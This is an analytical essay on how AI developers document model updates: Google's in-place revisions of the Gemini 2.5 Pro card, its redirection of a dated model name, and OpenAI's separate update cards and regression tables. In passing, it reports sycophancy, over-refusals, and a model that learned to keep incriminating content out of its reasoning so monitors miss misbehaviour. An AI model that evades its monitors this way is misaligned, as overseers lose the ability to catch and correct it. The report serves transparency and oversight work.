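For an update like GPT-4o's, a useful document could fit on one page. It would name the new version and the version it was compared with, describe the main changes in training, and give both versions' results on refusals, sycophancy and emotional reliance. It would also explain why the catastrophic-risk rating still applied and list concerns that testers had raised but couldn't measure. In April 2025, those concerns would have included the testers' sense that the model was slightly off.

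## Revising one card while checkpoints are replaced, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between March and June 2025 and revised a single model card in place. The revised card gave readers safety results for an update, which OpenAI's release notes for GPT-4o had lacked. But in May, Google pointed a dated model name to a newer version, so some customers got a different model without changing their code. The scores in the card changed too.

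### Three versions in ten weeks

Google offered the March version under two names, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 and gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. The first marked the model as "experimental" and the second as a "preview".

| Date in 2025 | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | March version (03-25) | None until April 16, then a card with five automated safety scores |
| May 6 | May version (05-06) | Revision of May 9, with scores for both versions and tests for catastrophic risks |
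| June 5 | June version (06-05) | The May 9 revision has no results for this version |
| June 17 | June version again, now "stable" and named gemini-2.5-pro | Revision of June 27 |

The last release changed only the model's name and status. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) confirmed in *Gemini 2.5* that the stable model was the same as the June 5 preview, so any test results for the preview also applied to it.

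Two weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's March launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published a model card, which critics saw as a breach of the company's promises at the White House and at an international summit. Google called that accusation "inaccurate", according to a later Fortune report. The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the launch and had no results on catastrophic risks. At least one AI governance expert called its safety information "meager".

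The May revision came much faster. Google announced on May 6 that it had already updated the card, but the revised card gives May 9 as the date of its last update. Google may have revised it twice that week, or announced the revision early.

### The redirected model name

Kilpatrick (2025) announced the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's developer blog, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. Near the end of the post, he wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version (05-06)", so customers didn't need to do anything to use the improved model. Simon Willison rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name, then wrote in *6th May 2025* that he wouldn't have bothered if he had read the post to the end.

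The post didn't specify which names or services the change affected. Developers worked that out themselves and shared their findings on Google's forum. They used the Gemini API, through which software sends requests to Google's models, and Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses.

| Service | Name requested | Version that answered, according to users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | May |
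| Gemini API | gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | March, until Google paused free access |
| Vertex AI | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | March |
| Vertex AI | gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 | March, with tight limits on use |

The evidence for the redirection is strong because Google's own API recorded it. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer posted a Gemini API response that listed the May version as the model, although he had requested the March preview. He had spent hours looking for a mistake in his own code. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), another user found on May 7 that the experimental name still returned the March version.

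The evidence for Vertex AI comes from a user who sent requests with settings that made the answers as repeatable as possible, then compared the outputs. Outputs from the two March names matched each other but differed from those of the May version.

Kilpatrick later announced a temporary pause in free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the Gemini API, citing high demand. Users said this ended API access to the model under its experimental name. Some suspected that the demand came from people looking for the March version, but they had no usage figures to support this.

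Google disclosed the redirection on the day it happened, so the many developers who called it "silent" were only partly right. Customers had no warning and no time to test the May version, and they could easily miss the notice in a post about better coding.

Google took eight days to respond formally in the main thread, according to the thread's title. In a separate thread, *Massive Regression*, a product manager for the Gemini API acknowledged that developers needed enough warning before a change, and promised early notice of any switch and clear guidelines on the stability of model names.

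Before Google withdrew the May version in June, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick gave notice that Google would turn it off after June 19. Later, when a paying customer asked in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* why the May version's answers had become worse, a reply explained that that version's name now led to gemini-2.5-pro. Redirecting a name keeps customers' applications running, whereas turning it off breaks them but lets customers know that they have to choose and test another model.

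### Developers' complaints and the published scores

Developers reported that the May version was worse at handling long documents, slower to respond and less willing to disagree with them. One wrote that many of their team's own tests were now failing. These posts are good evidence that the change disrupted people's work, but people who are happy with an update have less reason to join a thread of complaints. Google's May card has benchmark scores for both versions, so readers can check some of the claims.

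| Test | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench: writing code | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Aider Polyglot: editing whole files of code | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| SimpleQA: factual questions | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| Vibe-Eval: questions about images | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| MRCR: long documents, up to 128,000 tokens | 94.5% | 93.0% |

The May version did better on two coding tests and worse on the other nine tests with scores for both versions, usually by a point or two. Google described performance as similar across a range of abilities, with a significant improvement in coding. That is a reasonable summary of the size of the changes, but it omits the pattern of declines. Kilpatrick's announcement mentioned only improvements.

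Google's published score for long documents fell by 1.5 points, a smaller decline than the complaints described. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer cited a much larger fall on a public test of recall in long works of fiction, where the March version had scored 90% at 120,000 tokens. The two tests measure different skills, so both results could be right.

The fiction test also shows how a redirected name can mislead outside researchers. The scores listed for the March and May preview names were nearly identical, while the score for the experimental name was much higher. The developer explained that the score under the March preview name now came from the May version. Someone who saw only the two preview scores would have concluded that the update had changed nothing.

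The card has no test of sycophancy, so it can't settle the complaint about disagreement, and it is also little help with a complaint about refusals. The developer of an app for trauma survivors wrote in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* that the app's support for its users was disappearing without warning. Another user blamed the redirection. According to Techzine, the developer wanted Google to restore settings that had let the app handle sensitive material with users' consent, and Google said it knew of the report but didn't explain the change.

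Google lists "over-refusals" among the main safety limitations in both the April and May cards, in the same words. It didn't publish a refusal rate for either version, so the app's developer couldn't have used the card to check whether the May version refused more often.

### Safety results in the April and May cards

The May 9 revision of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that Google might update cards "to include updated evaluations as the model is improved or revised", a sentence that was not in the April card. It also has separate columns for the March and May model versions, so readers can compare them.

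The safety scores are percentage-point differences from the scores of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. A negative number in the first three rows means fewer violations of Google's content rules. A positive number in the last two rows is an improvement.

| Automated test | March version, April card | March version, May card | May version, May card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
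| Rule violations, several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
| Rule violations, images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

Three of the March version's scores changed substantially between the two cards, although its weights were the same. Google explained that it had improved its tests and grading, and that the new results weren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google left the old scores out of the revised card.

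Google also reran the tests on the March version, so the revised card shows that the May update made the model better at handling images and following instructions. If Google had reported only the May results, a reader who remembered the April card would have thought that the update made the model worse at both. Rerunning the tests is the best feature of the revision, and it follows the practice of testing both versions with the same grader.

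The comparison is less certain in two rows, those for tone and for several languages, because the March version's scores there changed only by rounding. Google may have left those two tests unchanged, or it may have copied the old scores. If it copied them and ran improved tests on the May version, the two columns aren't comparable in those rows.

Google also didn't publish the underlying violation rates. A fall of 8.6 points could be from 10% to 1.4% or from 40% to 31.4%. Google didn't give the number of prompts either, so readers can't tell whether the May version's slightly weaker result in several languages was noise.

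Google repeated only part of its other safety testing. Evaluators outside the model's development team had tested the March version against Google's safety policies. For the May version, the card mentions only their child safety assessment, which found similarly low violation rates.

### Tests for catastrophic risks

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below one, Google assumes that models developed before its next regular tests won't reach the critical level.

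The March version had crossed one alert threshold, for helping people carry out major cyberattacks, so Google reran some of its cyberattack tests on the May version. For biological and other weapons, AI research and deception, it relied on the March results. The May version solved 22 of 48 hacking challenges, compared with 21 for the March version, and Google concluded that this version hadn't reached the critical level.

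Google divided the work sensibly by repeating the tests where the margin was smallest. It marked the other tests "N/A" for the May version, so readers could see which results it had carried forward. But the card doesn't give numerical alert thresholds, so readers can't judge how much room remained. Google expected that a revision within months might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, so by the same reasoning the June version needed those tests too.

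### Problems with the revised text

Google missed some of the older wording when it revised the card. According to a footnote, the card now calls the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" throughout. But much of the section on catastrophic risks still uses "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which, with a date added, is the footnote's name for the May version. A reader could easily attribute the biology results to the May version, but Google hadn't run those tests on it.

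Google recalculated the March version's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as 0.73 relative to a good human solution. The card still lists the model's performance as roughly 10–30% of a human expert's, which doesn't seem to fit the corrected score and may be left over from before the correction.

The April 16 card had no RE-Bench score to correct, so Google must have published at least one more edition before May 9. The May card doesn't list earlier editions or give the replaced score.

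For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's list of model cards links only to the June 27 revision. To see which scores changed in June, a reader also needs the May card, which is on one of Google's file servers but can be found only with its address or a search engine. The Italian site Rivista.AI has a copy of the April card.

### The case for and against revising in place

The main argument for revising one card is that readers always know where to look. Links keep working, and a correction reaches everyone who opens the card. Because Anthropic used a separate addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, wrong figures stayed in the original card for four weeks. A single card avoids that problem if the developer checks the whole text when making a correction.

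Revising a card also suits models that a developer replaces every few weeks. Most of the description stays the same, and a new column of results lets readers see what changed without opening a second document. Google revised its card within three days of the May release. For customers whose requests had moved to the May version, the new results were far more useful than a note about better coding.

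The main objection is that a revision can erase evidence. A researcher might cite the April image score of −4.2, but a reader who opens the card a month later would find −0.8. The reader can't tell whether the researcher made a mistake or Google changed the test. A company could also remove an embarrassing result, and few people would notice. There is no sign that Google removed results for this reason, but outsiders need the old text to check.

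A customer who has pinned an older version can also lose its documentation. In May 2025, Vertex AI customers still using the March version could find it in a column of the revised card. If a later revision dropped that column, the official card would no longer describe the model they were using.

If SB 53 requires a report on an update, a revised card published three days after the release would be too late.

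On balance, revising a card in place works well for a short series of closely related versions if the developer keeps the old editions available. Without them, readers have to trust the developer not to remove anything important.

### What a revised card needs

A usable revised card needs the exact version name beside every result, including those in the text and charts. The developer should also state which results it measured on the new version and which it carried forward.

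Then it needs a change log. Google mentioned most of its May changes somewhere in the card, but readers had to gather them from footnotes and update paragraphs. A log for that revision could have looked like this:

| Change on May 9, 2025 | Reason | Version affected |
|---|---|---|
| Added benchmark, safety and cyberattack results | New version | May |
| Replaced text, image and instruction scores | New tests and grading | March |
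| Recalculated the RE-Bench score | Correction to match the method of METR, which created the test | March |
| Replaced the deception results | New versions of the tests | March |

Each entry should also give the old figure. With both figures and the reason, a reader can tell whether the model or the test changed.

Finally, the developer should keep every edition at a permanent address and link to it from the current card. This takes almost no work because the files already exist. Signatories of the EU Code's transparency chapter have to keep their old documentation anyway.

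### Google's practice in 2026

Google continued to revise some cards in place after June 2025. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card was already a revised edition in June, and Google updated it again in September. The list now shows it as a joint card for that model and an image model.

For the Gemini 3 family, Google has mostly given each numbered update its own card. It published a card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) the following February. It then published separate cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash in July, August and September 2026, about three weeks apart. That pace weakens the argument that a developer can't write a card for every update when updates are frequent.

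These cards are quick to produce partly because they share material. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and more on known limitations, so it works partly like an addendum, though Google calls it a model card. A later change to the 3.6 Flash card could alter what applies to 3.7 Flash.

Separate cards make overwriting less likely but don't rule it out. The 3.1 Pro card still has the sentence about updates as the model is "improved or revised". Google DeepMind's list gives one date per card and marks it "Updated" even when it is the release date, as it does for Gemini 4 Argon (October 13, 2026). Readers therefore can't tell from the list whether Google has revised a card since publishing it.

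The list also includes no earlier editions. In November 2025, Google posted its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) before the model's release and then withdrew it. An outsider saved a copy and warned that the official release version would soon make it out of date. Anyone comparing the two versions has to rely on copies like that one.

When Google retires a model, it now routinely redirects requests to another. In March 2026, it pointed the Gemini 3 Pro preview name to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *AI Model Tracker*. In October, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's notices.

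Since December 1, 2026, Google has also redirected requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a later-generation model with its own card. Google announced this a month ahead and warned that some customers would need to change their code. A customer who still uses the old name and looks up the Gemini 2.5 Pro card will read about the wrong model. A dated notice at the top of that card, with a link to the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, would prevent this mistake.

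## Publishing a separate card for each update, as OpenAI has done since late 2025

Google's revised card gave readers a single document to check but did not record what it had replaced. Since October 2025, OpenAI has usually published a new document for an update and left the old one in place. It has been less consistent than a list of its cards suggests, and some ChatGPT updates still got only release notes.

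### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

The practice began with the October 3, 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, in which OpenAI trained the model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. On October 27, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the October 3 version with the August 15 version and includes new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI reported that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

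This was a clear improvement on the release notes for GPT-4o, because readers got safety results for two dated versions of a model whose name hadn't changed. But OpenAI published the results 24 days after the update. It had also built the new tests around the problems it was trying to fix, so the results are better evidence about distress than about side effects in other areas.

| Update | What OpenAI published |
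|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3, 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card, 24 days later |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Update to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 16, 2026 | Release notes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Release notes, with safety scores in the August card |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 24, 2026 | Release notes, with safety scores in the August card |
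| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, August 6, 2026 | Separate card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October 7, 2026 | Separate card |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 26, 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 29, 2026 | Addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card |

The June update is the most important gap. The August card links to the release notes for that update, which suggests that it had no card of its own. The August scores show that it was more than a minor change. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 85.2% for the May version to 96.7% for the June version. On difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors, the score fell from 99.1% to 93.9%. OpenAI published these figures six weeks after the June update.

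The last document in the table appears on OpenAI's list of safety documents under a title that gives a model and a date, but not what changed or why. The title also leaves unclear which card the document supplements, since OpenAI had described September's Luna in an appendix to the Astra card and October's Luna in a joint card with Sol. One sentence on the list, such as "fixes a fault in image handling" or "retrained to refuse more requests about weapons", would let customers decide whether to read further.

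### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

The August card is a good example of an update card because two versions with the same name were in use at once. OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 family in July, with three models named Sol (the most capable), Terra (cheaper) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). On August 6, it put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, where they replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. People using ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, stayed on the July versions.

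OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month, as "GPT-5.6 Sol (July)" and "GPT-5.6 Sol (August)", and explains which products use each version and that the new versions don't replace the old ones. If OpenAI had revised the July card in place, it would have had to keep two sets of results in every section. An addendum would also have worked, but much of the original card concerns work with tools, and most ChatGPT users needed results for ordinary conversation.

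OpenAI measured safety behaviour at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use, and dangerous capabilities at the highest. This division is sensible because behaviour matters most at the settings people usually use.

### Which tests OpenAI repeated

OpenAI reran its behaviour tests on both models. The tests covered prohibited content, images, long conversations about mental health, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice and factual errors. OpenAI also published tests of behaviour towards users under 18 for the first time.

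OpenAI reassessed three categories of catastrophic risk against the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" means that it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

| Category | Tests on the August versions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | All four for High, two of three for Critical | High, below Critical |
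| Cybersecurity | A set of hacking tests, run on near-final checkpoints | High, below Critical |
| AI self-improvement | None | Below High |

All three decisions matched those for July, so OpenAI kept the same safeguards. Each model passed the High threshold on three of the four biology tests. On the two Critical tests, August's Sol scored slightly lower than July's and far below the thresholds. It scored 5.3% on predicting which proteins bind, against a threshold of 30%, and 12.6% on designing DNA sequences, against a threshold of 90%.

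OpenAI skipped the third Critical test, in which a model predicts how well variants of a virus's shell will package their contents. Its rule required scores to cross the threshold on at least two of the three tests, so a third result couldn't have changed the decision. But July's Sol had scored 0.529 on this test against a threshold of 0.600, a much narrower margin than on the other two, and running it again would have shown whether the margin was shrinking. OpenAI did run the test on September's GPT-6 Sol, which scored 0.534.

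The decision on self-improvement relied entirely on July's results. OpenAI's reason was that August's Sol had similar abilities to July's on "several intelligence evaluations". It didn't name the evaluations or give scores, so readers can't check whether the two versions were similar enough to justify this.

A smaller concern is that OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests on checkpoints it didn't release, so the results may not apply to the final models. OpenAI stated that it added no training designed to advance hacking skills after those checkpoints. A developer that tests an earlier checkpoint should always include a statement like this, and ideally a few quick tests that confirm it.

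### The self-harm regression

August's Sol had one statistically significant regression in the simulated conversations, on self-harm. In these tests, another model plays a difficult user over many turns, and the score is the share of the tested model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so the share of replies that violated the policies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

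The score on OpenAI's ordinary self-harm test, which grades only the final reply in a fixed conversation, hardly changed, from 93.7% for June to 93.4% for August's Sol. Without the tests on longer conversations, OpenAI might not have noticed the problem.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It wrote that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in trials with real users. It promised to keep monitoring after the launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

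The disagreement may have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI built the simulated conversations around cases that its models handled badly, and warned that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. But a trial can miss a real problem if the relevant conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 resembles those in the test, and each version handles a million conversations during the trial. Counting one reply per conversation, the old version would give about three bad replies and the new one about ten. Chance could just about explain that difference, even though the rate had tripled.

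The August card doesn't give the length of the trial, the number of conversations or the number of bad replies, so readers can't tell how reassuring the trial was. After the sycophancy failure of 2025, OpenAI had promised that good trial results would no longer outweigh certain behaviour problems, though it didn't list self-harm among them. The card did let outsiders see the conflict, but to judge the decision they would also have needed the trial's figures and, later, the result of the promised investigation.

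### How the comparison version changes the conclusion

OpenAI compared August's Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant because ChatGPT users were moving from that version to Sol. The card also has scores for two earlier versions, and comparing Sol with those would have supported quite different main conclusions.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | May version | June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
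|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |

August's Sol did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on four of these five tests, including self-harm, but worse than the June version on all five. The comparison with June is more useful to someone whose model changed on August 6. A developer that wanted to hide a regression could instead compare with the original version, which has the same product name.

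The last row shows why comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor isn't enough either. OpenAI classed Sol's 92.2% as comparable with June's 93.9% because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But June's score was already about five points below May's. OpenAI didn't discuss the total fall of about seven points since May, though readers can see it because OpenAI published all the columns.

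The word "comparable" also needs care because some of the test sets are probably small. Every extremism score in the same group of tests is consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If there were 53, June's version failed three and August's Sol failed five. By the formula given earlier, the 95% interval for the change would run from an improvement of about six points to a decline of about 14. The difference wasn't significant, as OpenAI said, but the test could easily have missed a serious decline.

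The wording can also hide improvements. OpenAI wrote that Luna was comparable with June's version "with the exception of gore", but Luna's gore score had risen from 82.7% to 86.5%. OpenAI described Sol in almost the same terms, although Sol's gore score had fallen. Sol had also declined on sexual content, and OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users.

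### The October results

OpenAI released new versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7 with their own card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Two of the under-18 scores had fallen sharply. The table adds earlier models' scores from the August card.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6, August | GPT-6, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Luna | 88.8% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 90.4% |
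| Emotional reliance, Sol | 92.7% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 77.0% |

The share of unacceptable answers rose from 1.6% to 9.6% for Luna on sexual content, and from 7.9% to 23.0% for Sol on emotional reliance. These tests use some of the hardest cases from real conversations, so the 23.0% is not an estimate of how often Sol's conversations with teenagers go wrong.

OpenAI compared the new versions with August's GPT-5.6, although the card's title, which describes an "October 2026 update" to GPT-6, could easily suggest a comparison with September's GPT-6 models. A plausible reason is that most ChatGPT users probably moved directly from August's GPT-5.6 to October's GPT-6, which would make GPT-5.6 the right comparison for them. The alias that follows ChatGPT's model, chat-latest, did not change between August 6 and October 7.

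The comparison with August was the wrong one for a customer who had already built software on September's GPT-6 Sol. If September's version had scored 75% on emotional reliance, October's 77% would be a slight improvement, and the fall since August would date from the move to GPT-6. If September's version had scored 92%, the October training would be the likely cause of the fall. A customer deciding whether to switch needs to know which is true, and the comparison with August doesn't show this.

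Comparing the scores with those of older versions changes the conclusion for Luna but not for Sol. Luna's 90.4% is slightly above the original GPT-5.5 Instant's score, so the October update undid a recent gain. Sol's 77.0% is at least 15 points below the score of every earlier version in the table.

The August scores in the October comparison exactly match those in the August card, so OpenAI may have reused them, as Anthropic probably did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, part of the fall could come from a change in the test. Sample sizes would help here too. In August, Sol scored 17 points higher than June's GPT-5.5 Instant on the under-18 eating disorder test, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences in that set of tests. A 15-point fall might not be significant either if the test is equally small, but it would still be a reason to use more prompts when testing for an important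 harm to teenagers.

### Comparison scores from other versions

A model's name doesn't always refer to the version tested at its launch, which can mislead readers who follow several cards. OpenAI warned in the August card that scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those published at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats this warning in one section but states in another that the scores "may reflect later versions".

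The appendix that OpenAI added to that card on September 22, for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, shows how confusing this can be. Its table, which gives the share of responses that were safe, has a column headed "GPT-5.6 Sol" with no month, although two versions with that name existed by then. Comparing the column with the August card suggests that it contains July's scores.

| Refusal test | July's Sol, August card | August's Sol, August card | "GPT-5.6 Sol", September appendix | GPT-6 Sol |
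|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe risk | 94.3% | 95.4% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Biology, dual use | 91.1% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| Cybersecurity, real chats | 98.1% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic tasks | 99.8% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

July's version was a reasonable baseline for Codex users, since Codex still used it in August. But OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol's result on real cybersecurity chats as a "modest" regression. Unsafe responses rose to 4.3%, up from 1.7% if compared with the figure in the appendix and from 0.1% if compared with August's. On the synthetic tasks, GPT-6 Sol stayed level or improved. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by keeping the month labels it had introduced six weeks earlier.

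### Tests that change between cards

A score can also change because OpenAI has altered the test. In both cards, it warned that policies, graders and data change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare a new score with one from an older card unless both appear in the same table.

OpenAI's tests changed substantially between the August and September cards. The main measure became the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. September's results for GPT-6 Sol leave out two of the three Critical biology tests in the August card and add three new ones. OpenAI also dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored almost perfectly on them. In the August card, it had already dropped two scenarios from its simulated hacking exercises for a similar reason.

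OpenAI made some changes within a single card. On September 22, it replaced the Astra card's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the earlier runs incorrectly. It also updated some of its alignment tests that day. It put Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix but left the old results in the main text, so two people could accurately quote different results from the same card.

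The card has a change log that records all this with dates and reasons, which is much better than Google's scattered notes. It doesn't list the old HealthBench scores, though. The safest way to compare versions over several updates is to use one table in one card and check which version each column describes. If no table contains both versions, the reader has to run a new test or leave the question open.

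### Disclosure and the decision to release

The strongest argument for a separate card is that it gives a developer a regular place to report bad news. The August card reported the self-harm regression, and the Astra card went further by listing a decline among its main findings. According to the Astra card, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. These changes make misbehaviour harder for OpenAI's monitoring systems to catch.

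In each case, OpenAI disclosed the regression and released the model. A card is usually the last step before a launch, after the company has made its decision, so preventing an unsafe release depends on the tests and the people with authority to stop it. In September 2026, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over safety concerns (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*), and it didn't need a published card to make that decision.

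Cards may still influence later decisions. An employee who knows that a regression will appear in a public table has a stronger argument for fixing it. Outsiders can use the next card to check whether the developer fixed it, but only if that card repeats the test and includes the old version in the comparison.

A model card can also miss failures in the surrounding product. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI announced a version for teenagers on August 18, 12 days after the August card. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse with the new teen mode. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and the parents' accounts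 received no alerts. OpenAI's under-18 scores measure the model's answers, so a perfect score wouldn't have revealed the missing alerts.

### Keeping track of frequent cards

Between June 26 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI published eight cards and addenda for its main GPT models, from a preview of GPT-5.6 to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and added two long appendices to the Astra card. That is about one publication every 14 days, not counting separate cards for images, voice and specialised models. Mowshowitz (2026) remarked on the pace at the start of his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, writing "We have to stop meeting like this," and he skipped material that looked as he expected to concentrate on what was new and important.

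Frequent cards can also lack detail. In *GPT-5.6*, his review of the preview card, Mowshowitz called the card a light read by his standards and noted that it lacked many things found in Anthropic's cards. The August card has 28 pages but omits the size and findings of the user trial, which a reader needs to assess the card's most worrying result.

Each card should open with a page that a customer can read in two minutes. Publishing fewer cards would be a worse solution, because the June update shows what happens when a model changes without one. The first page should name the exact snapshots and the products that use them, list every significant regression, and mark each result as new or carried forward. The main table should include three earlier versions where they exist: the one most users are switching from, the previous one with the same name, and an older one that stays in every card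 for at least a year.

OpenAI's August card already comes close to this. It separates versions by month, gives reasons for skipping most of the tests it omits, and has enough columns for readers to choose their own comparison. A separate card like this is easier to follow than an addendum or a revised original when an update leaves two versions in use under one name. An addendum of a page or two should be enough for a narrow fix to one model, if its title and first sentence explain what changed.

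## Telling users and developers that a model has changed

A clear first page on a card helps only people who know the new card exists. Chat app users mainly need to be told that the model has changed, because they usually can't switch back to the old one. Developers need time to test the new version and, ideally, the choice to stay on the old one. Researchers need the exact version name, and that version has to stay available so that others can repeat their tests.

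### What people using chat apps find out

When Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app didn't indicate the change. Google had announced the new version on its developer blog, which people who only use the app have little reason to read.

ChatGPT's users depend mostly on release notes, which vary in how much they reveal. The October 7, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* states precisely which model runs where. Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna, most other subscribers would get GPT-6 Sol, and the models in Work and Codex would stay the same. But the entry is mainly about interactive charts and calculators, and doesn't mention the lower under-18 scores in the card for the same update.

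The October 16 entry is vaguer. In it, OpenAI announces that GPT-6 Pro is faster, better at using tools and able to run several agents at once, but gives no new version name and doesn't say whether it retrained the model or changed the surrounding software. Readers therefore can't tell whether the earlier safety results still apply.

App users also get less warning of retirements than developers do. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI had removed the model before, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after some subscribers asked for more time. OpenAI says business customers kept GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3. Developers can still use two GPT-4o snapshots until January 2027, 11 months after most app users lost the model.

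Anthropic's Transparency Hub comes closer to what an ordinary user needs. It summarises each new model's safety results in plain language and compares them with an earlier model's, including where the new model is worse. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour, but under pressure was less likely to stick to what it believed. People still have to visit the hub to learn this. A message in the app on the day of the change, with a link to the summary, would reach many more of them.

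### What developers can check

Developers have more sources of information, but each has gaps.

| Means of notice | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | The changes a company chooses to describe | Regressions and small updates |
| Dated model name | Which snapshot the customer requested | Redirection to another version |
| Model field in the reply | Which named version answered | Changes that keep the same name |
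| system_fingerprint | That something behind the reply changed | What changed, and whether it matters |
| Retirement notice or email | The last day of service and a replacement | Changes before that day |
| Change log in a card | What the company altered in the document | Changes to the model that it didn't document |

The model field in a reply is the easiest sign of a change to monitor automatically. When software requests a model by an alias, this field normally shows which version produced the reply. A developer used it to confirm the Gemini redirection in May 2025. A customer can save the field with every reply and set an alert for when it changes.

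Some companies also let software look up model names directly. Anthropic's API can convert an alias into the exact model ID, according to the company's documentation page *Mendapatkan Model*. In June 2026, xAI began documenting a field that lists each model's aliases, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

OpenAI repaired image handling in GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 but kept both names, so checking names would not have revealed the change. The system_fingerprint field, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023, is meant to help detect changes like this. It is a short code for the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced a reply. A new code is a reason to rerun tests, but it doesn't prove that the model changed, because the code can also change when the customer alters the settings in the request.

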